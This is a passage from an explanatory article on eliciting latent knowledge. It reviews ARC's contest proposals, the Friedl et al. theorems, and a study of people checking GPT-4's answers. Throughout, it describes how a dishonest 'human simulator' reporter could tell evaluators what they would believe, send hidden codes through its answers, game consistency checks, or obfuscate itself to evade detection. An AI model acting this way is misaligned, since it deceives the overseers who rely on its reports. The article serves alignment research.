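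Demski's bad reporter is a translation of this kind. Changes to its notepad have the consequences that a person would expect from a theft, but the reporter generates them all itself, without using the predictor's knowledge of the room. Matching consequences are better evidence of honesty when the reporter is too simple to do this. Sutter and colleagues found that the translation needed for a perfect match became simpler as the language models trained, so simplicity does seem to reflect something real about the models. However, they know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. A strict limit would rule out the reporter with the notepad, but it would also rule out the honest reporter if the predictor's concepts were far enough from ours.

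## Comparing a reporter's answers across similar situations

Demski's test alters the predictor's state, and a dishonest reporter can exploit the change. The owner could instead leave the state unchanged, ask the same question about many ordinary episodes, and compare the answers. A human simulator treats each episode separately and gives whatever answer a person would find convincing, so each answer may look reasonable, but the answers need not be consistent with each other.

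Christiano and colleagues imagine two episodes with almost the same actions and footage. Tampering is obvious in only one of them, perhaps because the false picture flickers. The honest reporter describes tampering in both episodes. The human simulator describes it only in the one with the flicker, because a person would notice it only there.

The mismatch is only a clue, because the owner doesn't know what happened in the second episode. A small difference in the actions might have made the second attempt fail, and then "no tampering" would be true. But if the reporter's answers change exactly where people stop being able to see the tampering, and this happens in many pairs, coincidence becomes a poor explanation.

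### A screen that goes up faster and faster

Sam Marks turned this idea into a training rule and won $20,000 for it, the largest award listed in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*.

In the example, a robber steals the diamond while raising a screen in front of the camera. The screen plays a film of the room with the diamond in it. The first attempt takes one second to raise the screen, and each later attempt takes half as long as the one before. The tenth therefore takes 1/512 of a second, or about 2 milliseconds. Suppose the tenth is the first to fit between two frames, so the gap between frames is between 2 and 4 milliseconds.

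| Attempt | Time to raise the screen | Does the camera catch it? | Honest reporter: "Is the diamond in the room?" | Human simulator: same question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 s | Yes | No | No |
| 2 | 0.5 s | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | 0.25 s | Yes | No | No |
| 9 | 1/256 s (4 ms) | Yes, just | No | No |
| 10 | 1/512 s (2 ms) | No | No | **Yes** |

Almost nothing in the room changes between the ninth attempt and the tenth, but only the ninth leaves a trace on the film, so a person's conclusion reverses. The human simulator infers the state of the world from the footage, which can turn a tiny difference into a large one.

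Marks's rule penalises such jumps. Let *R*(*Q*, *z*) be the reporter's answer to question *Q* when the predictor's state is *z*. The owner looks for pairs of states *z* and *z′* that are very close, and penalises the reporter if *R*(*Q*, *z*) and *R*(*Q*, *z′*) are far apart. The owner can do this without knowing which answer is right. Questions about the positions of objects work best, because people expect those answers to change gradually.

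A human simulator that gave probabilities might pass more easily. A person who saw a faint smear on one frame might be only slightly suspicious, so the simulator's answers could shift gradually from "no" to "yes" over several attempts.

### Small changes in the predictor, large changes in the world

The rule relies on similar predictor states describing similar situations. That fails for the predictor that keeps a list of claims, because adding a single "not" can turn a description of a safe diamond into one of a stolen diamond. The honest reporter then has to change its answer and is penalized. The human simulator avoids the penalty if the predicted footage stays the same, because its answer stays the same too.

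The builder could train the predictor to represent the world more smoothly, for example by requiring the footage to change gradually as the state changes. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) doubts that such a representation always exists. Even where it does, small changes in the world can have large effects. A slight change in a ball's momentum can determine whether it clears the top of a slope or rolls back down, so an honest answer about where it is a few seconds later has to change sharply too. ARC looked for a definition of smoothness that would favour the honest reporter despite such cases, but didn't find one.

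An owner can avoid this problem by staging the series of attempts, as with the screen. The attempts are then similar because the robber does similar things, regardless of the predictor's internal state. But this limits the test to tampering that people can think of.

### Rewarding answers that vary

Other entrants proposed nearly the opposite, suggesting that the owner reward reporters whose answers are hard to predict, or whose answers change when the predictor's state does. When two episodes have identical footage but the diamond is stolen in only one, the human simulator gives the same answers for both, while the honest reporter's answers differ.

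A dishonest reporter can earn this reward by using the predictor's state as a source of random numbers. It works out which stories a person would consider consistent with the footage, then uses an arbitrary part of the state to choose one. Its answers vary and are all believable, but the variation has nothing to do with the diamond.

The builder can ask for *useful* variation instead. In the largest family of prize-winning entries, a second AI uses the reporter's answers to perform a task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state or defending the sensors. If the second AI has limited computing power, random choices among stories should not help it much.

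The reporter can still pass hidden information to the second AI through its choice of words. Restricting it to a few fixed answers mostly prevents that, but it can also send a code through its answers about facts that people can't check. ARC's example is the far side of the moon, about which the reporter could say almost anything without contradicting its other answers. The owner can avoid irrelevant questions, but whenever tampering is plausible, the footage also leaves relevant facts uncertain, including whether tampering took place. The reporter might then answer that question in whatever way best fits its code. ARC regards the assumption that the reporter can do this as more pessimistic than its usual ones, because sending information this way may take too much computation.

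### Requiring several reporters to agree

An owner might train several reporters on different data and keep those that agree. The Alignment Research Center objects that this helps only if some of them are honest. If training favours human simulators, most of the reporters will agree because they are all imitating people.

Relying on agreement also makes poor use of any honest reporters the owner has. Suppose the owner trains ten reporters and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of being honest. The chance that at least one is honest is 65 per cent, but the chance that most are honest is about 1 in 6,800. This is why ARC's emergency plan rejects an action if *any* reporter describes tampering. Christiano and colleagues add that this rule stops working if training rewards reporters for raising alarms or for differing from one another.

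Tests on language models suggest that shared mistakes are common. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. On 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. Using more accurate models may not help, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that they shared more of their errors.

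Choosing models from different developers helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often two models accept the same false claim. If the first accepts a share *p₁* of false claims, the second a share *p₂*, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then both accept

*p₁p₂* + ρ√(*p₁*(1 − *p₁*)*p₂*(1 − *p₂*)).

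Two models that each accept 20 per cent of false claims would both accept the same 4 per cent if their errors are independent, and 9.8 per cent if ρ is 0.36. In the study, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, which would reduce the share in this example only to 8.2 per cent. Gorbett and colleagues used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. With one type of probe, both models accepted 9.8 per cent of false claims in same-family pairs and 8.9 per cent in mixed pairs. With another type, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs.

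Asking one model the same question repeatedly doesn't help much either. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answer graduate-level science questions 50 times each. On questions where at least 80 per cent of its answers agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48 per cent of the time.

These models may not have known the right answers, so the results are more about shared ignorance than concealed knowledge. In the vault, the reporters would be even more likely to agree, because they all learned from the same people's judgements.

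Peer prediction is a more sophisticated use of agreement that rewards an answer for helping to predict other people's answers. Because everyone's answers depend on the same world, a true and informative answer should best predict the others. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies the method to language models and reports that it resists deception even when supervision is weak. But if nearly all the reporters imitate people, what a person would believe may best predict their answers.

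### A pattern that no single answer reveals

Agreement between reporters is weak evidence of honesty because they can all make the same mistake about the same episode. Christiano and colleagues also describe a check that compares one reporter's answers to different questions over many episodes.

Suppose the vault stops the robber 1 per cent of the time, and another 1 per cent of the time tampers with the camera so that the diamond looks safe. The tampering begins with an innocuous-looking feature of the actions, *X*, such as repeated access to one location in the computer's memory. When *X* is present, the predictor correctly puts the chance of tampering at 49 per cent. People can see *X* but don't know what it does, so they still put the chance at 1 per cent.

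When *X* is present, the diamond looks safe about half the time, although people expected it to look safe 2 per cent of the time. The human simulator explains each of these episodes as a person would, treating tampering and a successful defence as equally likely explanations, either of which is enough on its own. It therefore reports each in about half of these episodes and hardly ever reports both.

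| When *X* is present | Tampering | Diamond is safe | Both | Both, if the two were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest reporter | 49% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | 0.25% | 6% |

(ARC gives 0.5 per cent for the simulator's "both", but that is the share among episodes in which the diamond looks safe. The share of all episodes is half that.)

In the simulator's answers, tampering and successful defences almost never coincide. The owner can spot this without understanding *X*, by noticing that the diamond looks safe more often than people predicted and then checking how often the two explanations coincide. They might also rarely coincide in a real vault, for example because there aren't enough resources for both, but the simulator would still exaggerate the effect.

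### Can a dishonest reporter be consistent?

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) proposed this general kind of test for cases where nobody knows the right answers, such as chess positions. A single contradiction proves that something is wrong, but it is usually hard to prove that a model has none. For ELK, ARC asks whether a dishonest strategy could pass such a check and, if so, whether that strategy would be easier to carry out than honesty.

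ARC suspects that a dishonest reporter can always find a way to give consistent answers. Otherwise consistency alone would be enough to determine the truth, whereas people choosing between consistent stories also rely on assumptions such as a preference for simple ones. In the example with *X*, the reporter could start from the human simulator's answers, look for combinations of facts that would show a suspicious pattern, and adjust its answers until the pattern disappeared. It might even look *more* consistent than the honest reporter, since people's expectations contain mistakes. ARC doesn't know whether that would make the approach unworkable.

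Experiments support ARC's suspicion. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), people's labels in a task of guessing blog authors' gender were perfectly consistent but only 60 per cent accurate. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods that try to get the truth from a model without labels for the task, several of which rely on consistency. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy when a maths problem included a character who agreed with one of two proposed solutions, chosen at random. Whether the character agrees with a solution divides the solutions into two groups just as neatly as whether the solution is correct. Canavan and colleagues tested only fairly simple kinds of consistency and left more sophisticated ones to later work.

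Training a reporter on a check can also make the check useless. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". Accepting both is a visible contradiction, but accepting only the false one is consistent and just as wrong. Probes trained on both claims in each pair seldom contradicted themselves, so most of their remaining errors were ones a consistency check would miss. An owner gains more by keeping some consistency checks out of training and saving them for a final inspection.

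### Is cheating cheaper than honesty?

ARC's second question is the hopeful one. If the owner compares randomly chosen episodes, a dishonest reporter doesn't know which other answers its own has to be consistent with, and there are exponentially many possibilities. Christiano and colleagues compare this with a result in complexity theory about a weak checker who questions much more powerful "provers". A single prover can work out the most convincing thing to say, but two provers who can't communicate need a story that stays consistent whatever the checker asks the other one. In general, they can't find a false story that does this, even with exponential time. Honesty is therefore their best policy for a much wider range of problems than it is for a single prover.

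ARC argues, however, that most of the computation needed to look consistent depends on how people think, so it doesn't grow as the predictor gets larger. The exception is finding where people's expectations are wrong, as with *X*, which seems to require running the predictor many times. But a medium-sized model might find the same errors. If the human Bayes net has size *N*, the medium one 2*N* and the predictor 10¹²*N*, then even a million runs of the medium model would take about 1/500,000 as much computation as going through the whole predictor once. Translating honestly from such a large predictor could easily take more computation than cheating.

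Christiano and colleagues call this argument "very far from watertight". It depends on every check having a shortcut that takes little computation, and they have sketched such shortcuts for only one family of checks. They think it quite possible that an honest reporter could pass some check with much less computation than a dishonest one, and a builder needs to find only one such check. Training that combined this check with a penalty on computation would favour the honest reporter even if the dishonest one gave equally good answers. It would also fall outside the impossibility proof by Friedl and colleagues, which covers training that does not favour one equally capable agent over another.

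Honesty might not have to be the policy with the lowest penalty. A dishonest reporter might still have to learn to translate the predictor's knowledge if doing so were a useful step in its strategy, and the owner could then try to extract that skill and discard the rest. ARC considered it plausible, but less than 50 per cent likely, that improved penalties could force a typical bad reporter to rely on translation in this way.

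ARC was most excited about examining *why* a reporter's answers are consistent. People expect a diamond that is in the room after ten minutes to still be there after eleven. An honest reporter's answers meet this expectation because the predictor connects the two facts, perhaps through a strong link between two artificial neurons, while a human simulator's answers meet it because the simulator searches for stories that people would find consistent. A test that distinguished between these reasons would be hard to cheat, but ARC said it had no good account of what a "reason" is or how to use one in training.

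## A proof that feedback on behaviour cannot guarantee honesty

ARC's counterexamples are mostly informal stories about what training might produce. In June 2026, Friedl and colleagues formalised part of the argument. They proved that if a training method does not favour some equally capable agents over others, developers who grade only an agent's answers cannot be certain of getting an honest agent, even if every grade is right. The proof needs exact definitions of honesty, capability and what each party can see.

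### What each party can see

The definitions use causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with two extra kinds of node, one for an agent's decisions and one for the scores it receives. An arrow into a decision marks something the agent knows when it decides.

In the main example, an AI reads a report of the temperature, rainfall and wind speed, then answers questions about the weather. The diagram therefore has arrows from those measurements to the AI's answer. It also has a node for sunshine, which affects the measurements but which the station doesn't record. No arrow runs from sunshine to the score, because the developers don't know whether the sun was shining and can't grade the AI directly on it.

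A variable is *observable* for someone who has direct access to it when they decide, and *latent* for everyone else. Neptune was latent for the astronomers who inferred its position from irregularities in Uranus's orbit, and became observable for Johann Galle when he found it with a telescope in 1846. People with the same observations may differ in what they can infer. If a drone streams its laser scans to a human operator, the drone's AI can work out the shape of a building from points that may look meaningless to the operator. Similarly, the vault's owner and the AI have the same footage, and the diamond's location is latent for both, but the AI is much better at inferring it.

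Friedl and colleagues define an agent as a rule that chooses a way of answering for every possible change in its environment. Suppose the wind gauge jams at zero, the agent knows this, and the developers check its answers against another station. A capable agent would then stop repeating "no wind" and estimate the wind from the other measurements. An agent is *robustly capable* if it gets the best possible average score after every such change, a standard that no real system is likely to meet exactly.

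### Truthful answers and honest ones

An answer is *truthful* if it gives the variable's real value. It is *honest* if it gives the value that the agent itself thinks most probable. Let *B* stand for the probabilities in the agent's own model of the world and *o* for everything it observes. The answer *y* to a question about *Y* is honest if

*B*(*Y* = *y* | *o*) ≥ *B*(*Y* = *ŷ* | *o*) for every possible value *ŷ*.

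This is a modest standard of honesty. A reporter that thinks the diamond is 51 per cent likely to be in the room is honest if it answers "yes", even though the owner would want to know how uncertain it is. The definition would need changing for an agent that reports probabilities.

An honest answer can be false because the reporter lacks information or because it has a bad model of the world. For example, a football referee who trusts linesmen who are right 99 per cent of the time may repeat one of their rare mistakes, and nobody with the same information could have done better. Another referee has perfect linesmen but overrules a correct call because of a mistaken belief that someone has bribed them.

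Neither problem affects an agent that is capable enough and observes enough to settle the question. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, who co-wrote the paper, had already proved that an agent which copes with every change in its environment must have learned how that environment works. As the agent's ability grows, its probabilities approach the correct ones. Because its observations settle the question, the correct probability of the true answer is 1, so once the agent's error falls below one half, it must consider the true answer the most likely.

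Rewarding true answers therefore rewards honest ones. Even an agent that is unsure of the truth does best by reporting whatever seems most likely, as a referee would if an infallible video review checked every call. But developers can't reward the truth about variables that are latent for them, only agreement with an evaluator. If the evaluator's verdict is *E* and the agent's answer is *D*, the agent scores 1 when *D* = *E* and 0 otherwise.

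An *evaluation simulator* is an agent that always gives the answer the evaluator believes. It generalizes the human simulator, because the evaluator could also be a computer program or a person with AI assistants.

### When the evaluator makes predictable mistakes

Theorem 5.1 deals with mistakes in the training labels. The evaluator makes *learnable* mistakes if, given what the agent observes, the best guess about the evaluator's verdict on some training question differs from the best guess about the truth. Friedl and colleagues prove that every robustly capable agent is then dishonest and is an evaluation simulator. The score depends only on agreement with the evaluator, so the agent scores highest by giving the evaluator's most likely verdict. A robustly capable agent does this even though its model of the world is accurate enough for it to believe something else.

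Their example of the engineer who labels computer code shows what "learnable" means. Suppose 100 of the training snippets contain a timing fault that the agent always recognises and the engineer sometimes misses. These made-up numbers give the agent's expected score on them:

| Faults the engineer misses | Agent always answers "faulty" (honest) | Agent predicts the engineer's verdict |
|---|---|---|
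| 30, at random | 70 | 70 |
| 30, always in the longest files | 70 | 100 |
| 60, at random | 40 | 60 |

The engineer's random mistakes don't reward dishonesty if they affect fewer than half the snippets, because "faulty" remains the best guess about what the engineer will say. But if the engineer always misses the fault in long files, the agent can learn this and gain 30 points by copying the mistake. The agent also gains by being dishonest if the engineer misses 60 faults at random, because "correct" is then the more likely verdict on every faulty snippet.

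The formal proof shows that the best-scoring agent repeats the evaluator's mistakes where they occur in training, which is slightly less than the name "evaluation simulator" suggests. An agent that copied the engineer's judgement of long files and was honest about everything else would also get a perfect score. To conclude that the best-scoring agent simulates the engineer everywhere, we have to assume that it keeps maximising agreement with the engineer in new conditions.

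### How many mistakes can training tolerate?

Christiano and colleagues had argued informally for a similar conclusion, because any systematic error in the labels favours the human simulator. Some earlier writers saw this as the core obstacle to training an honest reporter. ARC was more hopeful, because training can still produce an honest reporter despite a few bad labels if something else in the training favours it.

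Suppose the training also penalises complicated reporters, and this penalty is 5 points lower for the honest reporter. If the training deducts 1 point for each mismatch with a label, it favours the honest reporter when the data contain four mistakes but not when they contain six. This doesn't contradict Theorem 5.1, which covers only agents that get the highest possible score from the evaluator.

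The number of mistakes grows with the amount of data, so a reporter that learns from fewer examples can be trained with a higher error rate. ARC estimates that if 10,000 labels are enough, any error rate well below 1 in 10,000 is acceptable. With a billion labels, the rate might have to be about one in a billion. ARC thought even this seemed achievable with enough care, though that much care over every label might be too expensive.

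Christiano and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the damage:

- The owner can penalise an answer only when a person is confident that some alternative is better. A reporter then loses nothing for failing to copy people's arbitrary choices. The weakness is that few predictions are clearly wrong. If the diamond stays in the room, a reporter that gave this a 10 per cent chance hasn't unambiguously made a mistake.
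- An AI critic can point out how a label might be wrong, and the person can withdraw it if they are no longer sure. ARC expects this to be fairly easy for a system that can predict both the truth and what people will conclude. But the owner has to get the critic to volunteer what it knows, which is close to the original problem.
- The owner can look for the few examples that push the reporter towards simulation, then label them again or throw them out. This requires some situations, kept out of training, in which the honest reporter and the human simulator are known to disagree.

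All of these help most when training already tends to produce an honest reporter, so ARC considered it more important to find out what kind of reporter training would tend to produce if the labels were perfect.

### When the evaluator makes no mistakes

Eliminating mistakes from the feedback would only make the honest reporter and the human simulator tie again. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, a blog post for general readers, compares the outcome to a coin flip.

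Theorem 5.2 is the formal version. Suppose the score rewards agreement with the evaluator's best guess, and the evaluator makes no mistakes under the training conditions but would make some under others. If the training method is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable in training, it may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

Suppose the engineer judges all 1,000 training snippets correctly. The trained agents then receive 1,000 new ones, including 250 with faults so subtle that the engineer would approve them. Assume both agents recognise every fault.

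| | Score in training | Correct answers on the new snippets | Score the engineer would give on the new snippets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest agent | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Evaluation simulator | 100% | 75% | 100% |

The developers see only the engineer's scores. If they try to improve the agent by adding the new snippets, with the engineer's labels, to its training data, they make things worse, because the data now contains the engineer's mistakes and Theorem 5.1 applies.

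To prove Theorem 5.2, Friedl and colleagues compare two scoring rules, one that rewards the answer most likely to be true and one that rewards the answer the evaluator judges correct. If the evaluator never errs in training, the same answers are best under both rules. An agent that always follows the second rule therefore performs perfectly in training, and an indifferent method may return it. That agent then gives the wrong answer when the evaluator is wrong, even though its abilities are intact.

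This result is a special case of a broader result about *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent remains capable in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal. If two goals call for the same behaviour throughout training but very different behaviour elsewhere, a training method that favours neither goal may produce an agent with either.

Economists have well-known ways to make people reveal what they know, but these depend on real rewards. In a sealed-bid auction whose winner pays the second-highest bid, for example, bidders do best by bidding what the object is worth to them, but the auctioneer has to hand over the object each time. A reporter in use may get no reward for its answers, so developers need training that leaves it with a lasting tendency to be honest.

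### What the theorem does not rule out

Theorem 5.2 shows only that training may produce a simulator. It gives no probability of this, and would hold even if only one training run in a million produced one. It therefore doesn't conflict with experiments such as the one by Li and colleagues, in which honesty about trivia carried over to honesty about secret objectives.

"Indifferent" also has an unusual meaning here. A method is indifferent between two agents if, *for all the developers know*, it could output either. The theorem follows almost immediately from this definition. If the method might return any agent that performs perfectly in training, and the simulator does so, then the method might return the simulator. Most of the work is in defining the terms exactly and showing that such a simulator exists.

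The theorem is therefore partly about what developers know. Even if gradient descent had a strong tendency to produce honest agents, it would still count as indifferent until someone had good grounds for ruling out the simulator. Such evidence could take a training method outside the theorem without any change to the method. According to the paper's abstract, the result covers every feedback-based strategy that depends only on behaviour. That seems too broad, because a method can grade only behaviour and still have a built-in bias towards, say, simple agents.

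The proof is also limited to questions about the value of a variable, which excludes questions about what causes what. Theorem 5.1 holds for almost all environments in which the agent's answer doesn't affect anything else that influences its score. This condition is a fairly good fit for a reporter that answers questions about recorded footage. It fits less well if the reporter's answers affect what the vault does next and the owner grades the reporter on the outcome.

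The proof's largest simplification is that the agent and the developers share one set of variables, so there is no ontology mismatch. By contrast, the Alignment Research Center says that all its counterexamples depend on a mismatch between the predictor's Bayes net and the human one. Friedl and colleagues have therefore shown that grading an AI's answers cannot guarantee its honesty even if it thinks in human concepts.

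But in that case an honest reporter has almost nothing to translate, so a mild preference for simple or fast reporters might be enough to select it. ARC's counterexamples concern cases where translation is difficult and such preferences may favour a dishonest reporter.

### Preferring a reporter for how it works

A builder who wants training to take sides can add a penalty that depends on how the reporter works. Training then minimises

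label loss + λ × penalty,

where λ sets how much the penalty counts. If the honest reporter and the human simulator match the labels equally well, the one with the lower penalty wins. Theorem 5.2 wouldn't apply to a penalty that reliably favoured honesty, but ARC found a counterexample to each one it tried.

A wide enough ontology mismatch makes the human simulator the simpler reporter, and Christiano and colleagues work out how this could happen in the Game of Life. An honest reporter has to store the pattern of cells that makes up each object, so its description grows in proportion to the size of the pattern. The human simulator needs only the rules for how objects behave, and their description grows more slowly, so the simulator is simpler if the objects are large enough.

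The builder could train a separate reporter for each question. The honest reporter would then have to translate only a few concepts, while the simulator would still need a complete model of human reasoning. This helps, but the translation of even one concept could be longer than that model. The simulator also may not have to learn its model of people from scratch, because a predictor that forecasts scenes with people in them has probably learned how they think, and the reporter can reuse this knowledge. ARC doubts that preventing this reuse would solve the problem, since the reporter could still learn to model people by itself.

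Penalising reporters for computation time helps only if the training questions are hard for the simulator but easy for the predictor, whose conclusions the honest reporter can reuse. Footage of an encrypted message wouldn't help, for example, because the predictor probably can't decipher the message any more than the simulator can. The builder would also have to show that honest translation saves more time than any other shortcut the simulator could take.

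Penalising a reporter for relying on late parts of the predictor's computation favours honesty in some cases. Suppose a robber hides the theft behind a fake screen, which rips long after the robber has gone. An honest reporter can report the theft as soon as the predictor has computed it. The human simulator has to wait until the predictor has computed the rip, because what a person will believe depends on the rip.

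A robber can reverse this order by rigging the camera before deciding whether to steal. Christiano and colleagues point out that a penalty on waiting rewards any shortcut that lets a reporter stop early. One shortcut is to answer "yes" as soon as it finds either that the diamond will be safe or that a person will believe so. If this ever saves time in training, the reporter may learn it, and it will then miss the thefts that matter most, which are the ones a person would also miss.

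Entrants in the contest proposed penalising reporters for consulting more of the predictor's variables. The Alignment Research Center replied that a few variables may sometimes determine what a person will believe, even when it takes many more to determine what happened.

An honest reporter is specific to one predictor. It might tell whether the diamond is present by checking whether the predictor's 38th and 187th nodes are equal, a check that would be meaningless in any other predictor. A human simulator needs only the footage and the actions, so it works with many predictors. Christiano and colleagues therefore considered penalising reporters that work with too many predictors.

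A dishonest reporter can avoid this penalty by memorising what its predictor looks like and giving nonsensical answers when attached to any other. It then works with exactly one predictor, which is the best possible result under the penalty. Memorising a large, irregular predictor would make the reporter much more complicated, so a penalty on complexity could catch it. But some enormous predictors have short descriptions, such as a model of low-level physics in which a vast number of atoms all obey the same few laws. ARC still saw significant promise in penalising reporters that work with many predictors when the reporter is much less complex than the predictor, which seems to be the typical case.

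Some entrants proposed training a series of reporters for increasingly powerful predictors, and penalising large changes from one reporter to the next. With a simple enough predictor, honesty may be the easiest way to answer questions. Each later reporter would then need only a small update to stay honest, while switching to simulating a human would require a whole new model of human reasoning. The Alignment Research Center notes that many machine learning researchers similarly hope that a system which starts out honest will stay honest.

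ARC's counterexample is a predictor that develops a second way of representing the world. In the Game of Life, it might first predict the movements of whole objects and later begin to track individual cells. Even if it relies on the cells only slightly at first, the honest reporter immediately needs a complete translation for them. Adding a human simulator to handle the new part may be easier. The reporter could then be honest about whatever the predictor represents in the old way and simulate a person for the rest. The owner might trust it because of its good record.

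### A human simulator in disguise

A builder could also search the reporter for the model of human reasoning that a simulator must contain. Entrants suggested training another AI to predict people's behaviour from the reporter's internal activity, or measuring how much the reporter has to change before it predicts people well. Both tests could use questions that people are unsure about, which the ordinary training data leave out. If the reporter is very useful for predicting people's answers to these questions, it is probably simulating people.

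The Alignment Research Center (ARC) responded with a deliberately disguised human simulator. Programmers can obfuscate a program by rewriting it so that it gives the same outputs but its workings are very hard to understand. In 2022, researchers widely thought that an extreme form called *indistinguishability obfuscation* was possible. ARC says this would make a reporter useless for almost anything except answering questions. Much simpler disguises would defeat the tests that entrants had proposed.

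The disguised simulator predicts people badly, just as an honest reporter does, so the test can't distinguish them. The disguise requires extra computation, but the disguised simulator may still need less than the honest reporter. If translation takes 1,000 units of computation, simulation takes 100 and the disguise another 200, the disguised simulator uses 700 fewer units than the honest reporter. The same trick defeats a stricter version of the penalty on working with many predictors, which also counts the predictors a reporter could *easily be adapted* to work with.

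This is one of ARC's less plausible-sounding scenarios, since gradient descent would have to find both a simulator and a way to hide it. Little would push it towards hiding the simulator unless the search for simulators were part of the training. An owner who searched only after training, perhaps with tools that read a model's internal activity, would have a better chance of finding an undisguised one. The counterexample also needs simulation to take much less computation than translation. If the two took similar amounts, the extra computation needed for the disguise could lead training to favour honesty.

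The Alignment Research Center (ARC) remained interested in the reasons behind a model's answers. One optional part of the programme described in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* is a tool to determine whether a model's outputs look good "for the right reasons".

### Labels do not fix what words refer to

Friedl and colleagues assume that every question refers unambiguously to one variable. Model theory, the branch of logic that studies when sentences are true under a given interpretation, shows that this is a strong assumption. An interpretation matches the words of a language with things in some collection. In ELK, the collection is the predictor's internal state, the sentences are people's labels, and training searches for an interpretation that makes every label true.

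Many dictionaries from human statements to the predictor's records can get every training label right. Suppose the vault also contains an egg in a box, and that in every training episode the diamond and the egg are either both safe or both gone. A reporter that matches "the diamond is on its pedestal" with the predictor's record of the *egg* gets every label right. When a thief takes only the diamond, this reporter answers that the diamond is safe. It accurately reports the predictor's record of the wrong object, without simulating anyone.

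An episode in which someone eats the egg would expose that dictionary, and more varied labels would expose others, but they can't expose them all. Kurt Gödel proved in 1929 that any set of sentences in a standard logical language has an interpretation that makes them all true, provided they don't contradict each other, and logicians have methods for building one. A reporter could similarly work out each answer a person would give, then construct a dictionary under which the predictor's state makes that answer true. The owner would be no better off than with a human simulator.

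An honest reporter's answers have to be true under the interpretation people intended, not just under some interpretation, and the labels don't specify which interpretation that is. The argument is less damaging in practice than it sounds, because a dictionary that changes with every episode is complicated. A preference for one short, fixed dictionary would rule that out, though this again raises the question of whether the right dictionary is short.

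Researchers could instead get evidence about meaning from something other than labels. The name "Neptune" refers to a certain planet partly because astronomers gave it that name in the 1840s and later speakers learned it from them. Similarly, researchers might watch a predictor during training and follow its concept of diamonds from when it first forms. They could then train a reporter on experts' interpretations of the predictor's parts. The reporter's answers would at least have to depend on what is inside the predictor. But the experts would now be the evaluators, and if they misread the predictor in predictable ways, the best-scoring reporter would reproduce their errors.

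## Experiments on people judging AI answers they cannot fully check

ARC's counterexamples and the proof by Friedl and colleagues concern what training could produce, and offer little evidence of how well people judge answers in practice. An owner questioning a reporter might want to do any of three things. The easiest to test is spotting a wrong answer, since researchers need only questions whose answers they already know. Spotting an answer that the model *knows* to be wrong is harder to test, because researchers also need separate evidence of what the model knows. To test whether people can tell an honest reporter from a human simulator, researchers would need examples of both.

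A person can have one of these abilities without the others. A judge who catches nine in ten of an AI's ordinary mistakes would catch none made by an AI that perfectly simulates the judge and gives only answers the judge would accept. Catching an honest mistake also doesn't show whether the AI would hide what it knows. Nearly all the experiments with human judges have measured only whether people can spot wrong answers.

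### Sixteen hours of checking

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) put people in a position much like the vault owner's, with a system that was usually right and knew more than they did. The researchers hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who each answered 48 two-choice questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. A 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 had answered 36 of the 48 correctly. The researchers told participants only that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

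For each question, participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be right. They read GPT-4's answer, revised their estimate, researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using AI, and then gave a final estimate. Half of the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer.

Participants with the research questions got 73 per cent right and those without got 74 per cent, a difference small enough to be chance. Each participant spent about 16 hours on the task, at 20 minutes for each of 48 questions, but on average they did no better than if they had accepted all of GPT-4's answers, which would have scored 75 per cent. Among the first 67 participants, those with the research questions did significantly worse than those without (72 per cent against 74), but the remaining 39 showed no such difference.

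When GPT-4 was wrong, participants were on average more confident in its answer after trying to check it than before. But their confidence grew less for wrong answers than for right ones, so they could tell them apart to some extent. The research questions reduced people's trust in GPT-4 only when it was right.

Participants' explanations suggest why. Many treated finding no evidence against the answer as a reason to believe it. One wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be correct. The research questions GPT-4 suggested often misled them. Experts who looked at the 12 questions GPT-4 answered incorrectly thought that only 39 per cent of its suggestions would help a non-expert find the right answer.

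People can reasonably become more confident in an answer after researching it and finding no contradiction. Suppose someone starts out 75 per cent sure of an answer, and research turns up a contradiction for 30 per cent of wrong answers and 5 per cent of right ones. Finding no contradiction should raise their confidence to about 80 per cent, and finding one should lower it to about 33 per cent. Their confidence would rise slightly for seven in ten wrong answers, but their average confidence in wrong answers would still fall, from 75 per cent to about 66. It should fall for anyone who gives the evidence its proper weight, but the participants' average rose. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. With only 12 wrong answers in the study, a few misleading web pages could also have contributed.

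The researchers tested only simple aids on two-choice questions with judges who weren't experts, and they think expert judges or longer debates might give different results. They write that the null results "say little regarding the promise of scalable oversight more broadly" (scalable oversight is the attempt to help people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves). A current model would probably write better research questions, but its remaining mistakes might be harder to find.

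The study measured whether people could spot wrong answers. Nobody checked whether GPT-4 knew the right answers to the 12 questions it got wrong, so its errors may all have been honest mistakes.

### When deferring looks like oversight

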